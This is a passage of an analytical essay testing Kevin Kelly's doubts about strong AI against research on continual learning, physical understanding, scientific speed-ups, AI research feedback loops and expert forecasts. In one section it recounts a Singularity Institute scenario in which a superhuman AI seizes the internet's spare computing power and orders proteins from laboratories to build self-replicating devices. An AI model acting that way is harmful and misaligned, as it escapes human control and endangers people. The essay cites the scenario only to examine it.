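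Models can do much better when they keep notes. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep a file of useful methods as they worked through a series of problems. One task was to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of these problems without the file, and 99 per cent once it had written a short program to try the combinations and saved it there. It improved without any change to its weights, so the claim that these systems can't learn from experience at all is false.

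A file of notes has limits, however. The model has to find the right note at the right moment, and a long file leaves less room for the task. Some skills are also hard to write down. People don't learn to recognise a forged signature just by reading instructions, and a model may not be able to either.

Changing the weights avoids these problems but causes another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so adjusting it to store something new can damage something old. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they taught a model new facts by ordinary retraining, its score on questions it had previously been able to answer fell by 89 per cent. They then used a model with a large bank of separate memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary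 text did. This model learned about as many new facts, but its score on the old questions fell by only 11 per cent.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues had a model answer each question without help. A second copy of the model, which was also given a worked example, calculated a probability for each word of that answer, and training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. Training the model on its own answers disturbed its other abilities less, and it learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

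These experiments taught small models a few skills or sets of facts, whereas a good employee keeps learning for years, mostly without anyone preparing the lessons. The gap Kelly describes has therefore narrowed but not closed, and he is right that nobody knows whether present designs can close it.

We also can't infer much from the fact that a commercial chatbot doesn't update its weights every night. A model that learned from every conversation could pick up false claims or reveal one customer's secrets to another, and its developers would have to repeat their safety tests after each change. So developers have good reasons to keep the weights fixed even if they know how to change them. Some jobs may also need only good notes and a new model every few months.

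### A grasp of the physical world

In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. Developers now train their leading models on images as well as text, and some train separate models on video, so the useful test is whether such systems learn how objects behave or only what they look like.

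Saman Motamed and colleagues tested whether video generators can predict physical events in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025). They filmed real events, such as objects falling or colliding, showed the generators the opening seconds or a single frame, and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. A score of 100 per cent meant that a generated video matched the real one as closely as two recordings of the same event matched each other. The best model scored about 30 per cent. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic videos but was among the worst at predicting events.

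Kelly's example of common sense is knowing that objects don't vanish when they are out of sight. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, tested AI models on this in *IntPhys 2* (2025). They made matched videos that differed in whether the events were physically possible. In some, an object passes behind a screen and either reappears or is gone. Because the scenes otherwise look alike, a model can't succeed by relying on an incidental visual cue. People were nearly always right, while most models did about as well as guessing.

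Both tests are more than a year old and reveal little about the video models of late 2026, but they show that a realistic video is poor evidence of physical understanding.

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training on data from about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home. It could put dishes in a sink it had never seen, but moving dishes was a familiar task. An unfamiliar task in a new home would be a much harder test.

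Longer chores are still difficult. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 set 50 household tasks in a simulated home and supplied demonstrations of each. The winning team scored 26 per cent, with credit for partly finished tasks. As with the Tower of Hanoi, one slip can make a robot fail a twenty-step task, so a low score doesn't show that the robot understood nothing about the room.

LeCun thinks AI needs a new design to close the gap, while Kelly thinks the main bottleneck is data. On The Technium, Kelly describes where more data might come from. People upload about a million hours of video to YouTube every day, and millions may soon wear glasses with cameras. Robots also record what happens as they work, so he expects companies to sell early models at a loss to get the recordings. Spending more on data should reduce present failures if Kelly is right, but it will help much less if LeCun is. A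 robot's failure in a kitchen today fits both explanations, but researchers could test them by training the same design on far more data and seeing whether it still fails.

A clumsy robot is also weak evidence against strong AI, because strong AI doesn't need hands. A machine could plan a bridge without being able to lift a girder, but it would need to predict how the girder bends. Failing to predict what happens when objects collide is therefore stronger evidence against strong AI than failing to fold a shirt.

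## Whether more intelligence brings faster discovery

Many believers in the singularity expect that a machine with everything present systems lack, and smarter than any scientist, would cure diseases and redesign itself within days. Kelly thinks discovery takes much more than thinking, so he doesn't expect such fast progress.

Kelly made the argument in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He imagined that the world recognises a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation that studied the prospect of superhuman AI. In that scenario, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it works out how to design proteins, then emails orders to laboratories. Two days after that,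 a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices.

When Kelly criticized thinkism, he wrote that nothing in nature seemed to rule out a machine as smart as us, or probably a smarter one, and that it might well arrive before 2045. He later called superhuman AI a myth and doubted whether such a machine makes sense, but his case against thinkism doesn't depend on those doubts.

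### The time that thought can't remove

Kelly's safer claim is that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter. Researchers with a fast simulation of a cell still have to check it against real cells, which means waiting for the real processes to finish.

Suppose a project lasts ten years, of which the researchers spend three thinking and seven waiting for experiments to finish. If a machine does all the thinking instantly, the project still takes seven years. It is only 10/7, or 1.43, times as fast. In general, let w be the share of the time spent waiting. If thinking becomes m times as fast and better thinking divides the waiting by k, then

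speed-up = 1 / (w/k + (1 − w)/m)

The table uses a w of 70 per cent and instant thinking, and assumes that the experiments run one after another.

| Experiments still needed | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Half | 3.5 years | 2.9 |
| One in seven | 1 year | 10 |
| One in a hundred | 26 days | 143 |

Kelly is right about the first row. But a better scientist also chooses better experiments, and the speed-up depends almost entirely on how many experiments she can skip. Kelly partly conceded this in 2017, when he wrote that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths.

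### Is intelligence only a small part of discovery?

Kelly also makes the bolder claim that thinking is "maybe even a small part" of science. He defends it at more length in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, where he says IQ is overrated. He argues that the most innovative theories don't necessarily come from the smartest people, that imaginative scientists often succeed where cleverer ones fail, and that some scientists succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. He expects AI to turn intelligence into a commodity, while people supply the imagination, perseverance and intuition.

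Kelly's list is a weak argument about strong AI, though it may describe human scientists fairly. Imagination and intuition are cognitive abilities, so a machine that could do the full range of human cognitive work would have them too. Perseverance ought to be easy for a machine that never gets bored. That leaves data and experience of the world, so what remains of his argument is the safer claim about experiments.

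### Can a better thinker do fewer experiments?

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013), arguing that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run more of them at once and choose the most useful ones. He suggested that it might learn from ten experiments what a lesser mind would need a thousand to discover (the last row of the table), but he had no evidence for that ratio.

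His historical examples are better. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. People had lenses for thousands of years before anyone built a microscope that could show a cell. In such cases people seem to have lacked only the idea. However, these examples look stronger in hindsight because we already know which ideas worked. The ancients would have had to pick the balloon out from many equally plausible ideas that don't work.

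Anissimov also points out that people can recognise Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels, so a mind may need much less information than we would guess. But they can do this only because they have already seen pictures of him.

Running experiments in parallel has a similar limit. Anissimov describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 chemical samples at once, which helps greatly in the search for drugs. But parallel testing doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. It also doesn't shorten any single experiment, so a thousand ten-year studies of ageing started today would still take ten years.

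Proteins, the subject of the scenario Kelly attacked, are the best test of the dispute so far. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting most shapes accurately, and DeepMind later published more than 200 million predictions. Kelly had written that thinking about potential data "will not yield the correct data", but a computation now usually yields a protein's correct shape. However, AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and it has not led to the self-assembling devices in the scenario.

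Kelly has since given an example that supports the other side. In his August 2026 essay on The Technium about the lack of a theory of intelligence, he writes that engineers spent decades building inefficient steam engines before anyone understood that power comes from a difference in temperature, not from temperature alone. Once they had the theory, they knew which problems were worth solving. A better thinker in 1800 might therefore have found the theory sooner and spared them many failed engines. Kelly also says in the essay that progress comes from new tools, such as the microscope, and predicts that AI will probably matter more than the microscope, the telescope and the cyclotron combined.

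Better choices about what to test can also save money without saving much time. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients. A machine that could identify the successful drugs in advance would cut the number of trials per successful drug to about a tenth, but each of those drugs would still need a trial. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to last long enough for some patients to have them.

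### The returns to intelligence

Some believers in powerful AI don't commit the fallacy Kelly describes. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists much the same obstacles as Kelly, including the speed of the outside world and the need for data, but thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of them.

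e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes his forecast that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. To speed up the ten-year project above by that much, thinking would have to be instant and waiting would have to fall to a seventh of its current length. Kelly also says AI will accelerate discovery significantly, but he has never said by how much, so it is hard to tell how much the two men disagree.

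Amodei's main evidence is that a small number of researchers make many of the most important discoveries, often several each, which suggests that talent is scarce. This may be partly true, but successful scientists also attract more money, equipment and students. He also mentions CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers first noticed in 1987 and turned into a tool for editing genes only in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have seen this use sooner, but researchers spent much of that time on experiments to find out what the system did.

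The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to quantify the disagreement. He treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The effect of AI then depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much a weak task holds up the others. He represents the strength of these bottlenecks by a number θ. If θ is −1, progress follows the harmonic mean of the output of all the tasks, which depends mostly on the lowest values.

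With θ at −1, his results for an infinitely capable machine follow a simple rule. If the tasks that the machine does *not* do used to take a share q of the budget, then

speed-up = (1/q) × (1/q)

One factor of 1/q comes from finishing the machine's tasks instantly, and the other comes from the money this frees for the laboratory's remaining tasks. In Jones's example, machines already do tasks that account for a third of spending, so q is two-thirds at the start and falls as AI takes over work from people.

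| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | q | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 |

Making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do would barely double the pace of discovery, while having them take over nearly all tasks would increase it far more. To reach the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do now, however well it did them. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is cognitive, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

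These are upper limits, and they depend on θ, which economists have estimated mostly from how research teams perform with different people rather than different machines. Jones adds a persuasive example from his own field. A computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. The rule also assumes that money can buy faster experiments, which is often false for living things. On the other hand, AI never makes an experiment unnecessary in these examples, and that is the saving that matters most to Anissimov.

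### Discovery and use

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the benefits come from using a technology rather than inventing it. Companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades.

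Early adoption figures fit this view. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The two also argue that AI might make science worse. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam. If scientists struggle to absorb the papers they already have, more papers will add to the backlog.

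Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a new cure will reach patients quickly. It is a weaker reason to doubt that discovery itself will speed up, since a mathematician can use a new model on the day it comes out. It is weakest for AI companies, which use their own models before anyone else can.

### Mathematics: fast results, slow checking

If Kelly's claim about experiments is right, AI should help most in fields that need few physical experiments. Mathematics needs almost none, and AI has had its most dramatic results there.

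In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in geometry, for a special class of shapes called CM abelian varieties. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. OpenAI selected and described the manuscripts itself, and we can't tell from their number how many contain an idea that mathematicians will care about.

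A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what its author says it means. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need much more work. At two weeks for each of the 722, one expert would need about 28 years. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of bottleneck to a toll booth, though a machine that can translate its proofs into Lean can remove much of it.

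Finding a solution in a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a different achievement from proving something new. The problems that Paul Erdős left behind show why the difference matters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of more than a thousand of them. In October 2025 people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that the list marked as open, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Three months later, GPT-5.2 and a system from the company Harmonic produced a proof for problem 728, and Lean checked it.

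Mathematics counts against Kelly's bolder claim, because the work is almost entirely thinking and machines are doing more and more of it. This doesn't undermine his claim about experiments, which was about biology, physics and the invention of new kinds of mind.

### Software: more code than products

Programming also needs no laboratory, but AI's results there are less impressive. In an independent study, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, according to a September 2026 account from MIT Sloan. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

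The speed-up formula gives an estimate of how much work other than coding limits releases. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work of producing one. The estimate is rough because more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, and some of the extra code may have little use. But it fits what programmers say about their jobs, which also include working out what customers want, reviewing other people's changes and fixing what breaks.

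People, rather than natural processes, cause these delays in software, and a strong AI could by definition take over most of what those people do. The present bottleneck in software is therefore evidence about today's tools, whereas the time a mouse takes to age would limit any machine. Downloads are harder to increase, because a more intelligent developer can't give users more time.

### Biology: who did the discovering?

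In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic is describing its own product and the Copenhagen group stands to gain credit for the discovery.

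If the group is right, the case looks much like Kelly's picture of science, in which years of laboratory work come first and a machine helps to interpret the results. That help may still have been valuable, but we can't measure how much time it saved because nobody tested how long the group would have taken without Claude.

A related question is whether language models help beginners do real laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), partly because they worried that such help could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them five tasks that together represent a common procedure in virology.

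Only 5.2 per cent of the people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference means nothing. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.6.

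The trial is the best evidence available that good advice doesn't quickly make people skilled at lab work. It does not show that AI is useless in biology, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025. It also tested beginners following known procedures, not experts trying to discover something. An expert who can already grow cells may gain much more from AI suggestions about which cells to grow.

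### AI research and its own bottlenecks

AI research matters most to the argument, because Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to speed up the design of better machines. This research relies on experiments more than mathematics does, but less than biology does. Researchers write code, which AI can do quickly, but they test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time.

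Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself, using its own models to rate the work. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The two findings are easy to reconcile. If the 26 per cent were a share of research time, and Claude did that work instantly, the rest would still take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do the work that now fills half the time. But a share of tasks may be very different from a share of time, and Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead.

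METR estimates that test scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, close to a doubling of the earlier rate. The estimate doesn't measure how much research Anthropic's staff get done, so it also includes the effects of anything else that improved the models, such as higher spending.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design. Anthropic's figures make that claim look too confident, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on it. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

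### When a loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, because research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose the first doubling of some AI ability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Whether later doublings come faster or slower depends on how much each one speeds up the researchers.

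| Effect of each doubling on research speed | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 16.8 | 23.5 | 32.9 | 46.1 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 12 months | 14.0 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 22.2 |
| 1.6 times as fast | 12 months | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.6 times as fast, up to a limit of 3 times | 12 months | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 |

In the second row, AI cuts the time for the fifth doubling by more than half, but progress still slows down. The loop sustains itself only in the third row, where the gain from each doubling is greater than the extra difficulty. If nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings would occur in that row within eight years.

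The last row adds Kelly's bottleneck. If a third of research time is spent waiting for training runs, and AI can't shorten the wait, research can never go more than three times as fast as it did at the start. The first three doublings look exactly like an explosion, and then progress slows. We therefore couldn't tell from a year or two of accelerating progress which of the last two rows we were in.

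Jones cites a study in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over roughly 21 doublings, the number of researchers needed rose by about 15 per cent each time. If AI research got harder at the same rate, each doubling in ability would need to speed up research by only a little over 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. That is encouraging for Good's argument, but nobody knows whether AI research resembles chip design in this way, or how long such gains could continue before training runs became the limit.

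Amodei expects a loop of this kind but doubts that it will matter as much as people imagine. In a footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the loop's effect, which puts him closer to Kelly than to Good on this point.

Developers can raise the limit by buying more chips, as long as they can afford them. They could also learn more from each training run. Kelly himself says that a theory of intelligence would let them know in advance whether an approach was worth a $100 million run. If AI researchers, human or artificial, find such a theory, they will need fewer experiments, and the limit of three times in the last row will rise.

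## What experts forecast, and how earlier forecasts fared

Nobody can calculate when strong AI will arrive, because nobody knows how fast AI research is getting harder or how much machines will speed it up. People who want an estimate usually ask AI researchers. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who replies, and researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field.

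### The surveys

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. The audience, which included all the living participants in the original workshop, voted on multiple-choice questions. The organisers never published the votes, but Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, obtained some of them. 41 per cent of voters said machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", and another 41 per cent said this would take more than 50 years. Some of those who chose "never" may have been thinking of consciousness rather than the ability to do a job.

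In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a survey about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a lower bar than strong AI. They invited the 100 most cited authors in AI, members of the Greek AI association, and people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and the most cited authors only 29. People who go to a conference on AGI presumably think it is coming. The conference attendees' median date was 2040, the same as for the whole sample, while the most cited authors' median was 2050. Some sceptics also refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, to see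 whether non-respondents were more sceptical, but only three answered.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought the press relied too much on surveys like this. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are senior researchers, when they expected superintelligence, and gave them four answers to choose from. He announced the result in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016). According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never.

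These answers don't support Etzioni's headline. "More than 25 years" could mean 26 years or a thousand, and someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may be very worried about it. Stuart Russell, who has warned about the dangers of AI for years, chose that answer himself, as he and Allan Dafoe wrote in their MIT Technology Review reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

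AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the best-known series of surveys. It writes to researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and it has kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that its definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, is deliberately more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's.

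The fourth round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The answers therefore predate nearly two years of rapid progress. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

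In 2025, a panel convened by the AAAI asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. About three quarters thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

The most recent large survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

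| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question | Median answer | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | – | When will machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence? | More than 50 years | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | When is there an even chance of a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human? | 2040 | 4% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 | 41% | When will we achieve superintelligence? | More than 25 years | 25% |
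| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | When is there an even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same | 2059 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same | 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 after screening | 10% | Same | 2042 | – |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 | – | Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? | No date; about three quarters doubt it | – |
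| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Standing panel | – | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100? | 2050 | 20% chance of not before 2100 |

The share of researchers who answer "never", shown in the last column, seems to depend more on the question than on the year, so the column doesn't necessarily show researchers giving up the belief that strong AI is impossible. The share was high when the question was about every aspect of human intelligence or about superintelligence, and low when it was about doing most jobs as well as a typical person. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a fairly undemanding definition of AGI. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only 3.9 per cent said nobody could build it. That is almost exactly Müller and Bostrom's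 figure from more than a decade earlier.

### What the 2050 date leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so to get the overall chance of AGI by a given year, we have to multiply the conditional chance by 0.8.

| Year | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
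|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the middle column reaches 62.5 per cent, around 2057 or 2058. The date is approximate because the calculation treats the medians of separate questions as one person's answers.

In this case the difference is only seven or eight years, but it could be much larger. A sceptic might think there is only a 5 per cent chance that AGI will ever exist, but that if it does, it will come from a lucky breakthrough by 2035. Her conditional date would then be earlier than nearly every enthusiast's.

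Other surveys also set a condition, which newspapers usually omit. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and AI Impacts uses a similar assumption. Someone who expects a war or a worldwide ban to stop AI research in 2030 could still truthfully answer 2035. The medians therefore estimate when strong AI would arrive if nothing stopped the research.

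The institute also asks when its panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. Researchers have been arguing since early 2026 about whether it already exists, so agreement could take years. Predicting what a panel will say is different from predicting the event. The institute revised its first report after readers objected to how it had presented the answers to a question about what a panel would say, according to an update in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

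Finally, a median doesn't show how much experts disagree. In 2025 the institute asked its experts how likely AI was by 2040 to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60 per cent. But a quarter of the experts said about 81 per cent or more and another quarter said about 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Across all their questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

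### Every task or every job?

AI Impacts asks about the same future in two ways: when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do every *job* better and more cheaply. For each question, the table shows the median forecast of the year when the chance reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
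| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the first figure, as AI Impacts originally did, but later publications give 2060.)

These answers are inconsistent. Researchers expect machines to be able to do every job more than half a century after they can do every task. But a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. If anything, machines should be able to do every job first, because many tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

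According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The phrase "every job" may make people think of judges, priests and nannies, and of customers who would refuse to deal with a machine, although the question is only about what machines could do. Or people may find it much easier to imagine a machine doing any task they can think of than replacing a particular colleague. Either way, quoting 2042 as the date the field expects is misleading without also mentioning 2098.

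The direction of change is more informative than either date. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the forecast date moved 18 years earlier for every task and 66 years earlier for every job. AI Impacts used the same wording each time, so wording can't easily explain the shift.

The Cybernews poll contains a similar puzzle. Of the 103 researchers, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five, for a total of 68 people. But 54 researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Only 35 were outside the first group, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough very soon, which would make their answers consistent. Anyone who said both that AGI exists and that it still needs a breakthrough presumably had a different idea of AGI in mind when answering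 the second question.

### Forecasts by named people in 2026

The heads of AI companies expect strong AI much sooner than most researchers do. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the warnings from these companies. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027, which he largely stood by at Davos in January, is more than twenty years earlier than the panel's median, and Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 is about twenty years earlier. Definitions explain some of the difference but not all of it, because Amodei's "Nobel laureate across many fields" is at least as demanding a standard as the panel's 90th-percentile professional.

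AI Futures, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts for the Automated Coder, a milestone that is easier to recognise than AGI. An AI reaches this level when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group reports that its expected dates have moved slightly earlier. Its original model relied on METR's time horizons, so the doubts about how well those horizons reflect real work also apply to the model.

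Sceptics rarely name a year. Kelly's sketch of a world fifty years from now is about as specific as he gets. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them in public ever since. *Predictions Scorecard* uses three forms: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, and "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before 2050. He predicts that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. If Amodei is even roughly right, that prediction will fail long before then.

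### What became of the early forecasts

Early optimistic forecasts fared badly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including one from the proposal for the original Dartmouth workshop, which suggested that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

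A computer did beat the world chess champion, but in 1997, nearly thirty years late. The computers of 1985 could not do most of a receptionist's work. Alan Turing made a more modest prediction in 1950, that by 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner about 30 per cent of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Language models did so about 25 years late. A forecast that comes true thirty years late may have been right in principle, but it would not have helped anyone who planned around the original date.

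Not everyone in the field was so hopeful. In 1972 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom reproduce his results as percentages: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty, and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to only 62, so they look more like head counts. About 70 per cent of those who answered expected it to take fifty years or more, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also reports that a majority held this view. The fifty years ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The researchers who chose ten or twenty years were wrong, and the largest group, which chose more than fifty, was right.

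Dreyfus was the most famous early doubter. In 1965 he compared AI to alchemy, and in 1972 he argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that programs following explicit rules would never capture common sense or skill. He scorned the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 one beat him. But his main forecast held up much better than those of his opponents. Rule-based AI stalled, as he had predicted, and the later successes came mostly from networks that learn from examples.

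But Dreyfus didn't notice when the situation changed. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in November 2012, and he refused it, referring to "the failure of all work in AI". That autumn a neural network had won the ImageNet contest, a win that began the run of successes that led to today's language models.

The other influential doubter was the mathematician James Lighthill, whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he blamed the disappointing results on "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows much faster than the size of the problem. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking two moves ahead means checking about 900 sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking about 650 billion. Programs that did well on toy problems were therefore useless on real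 ones. The council cut most of its support for AI research.

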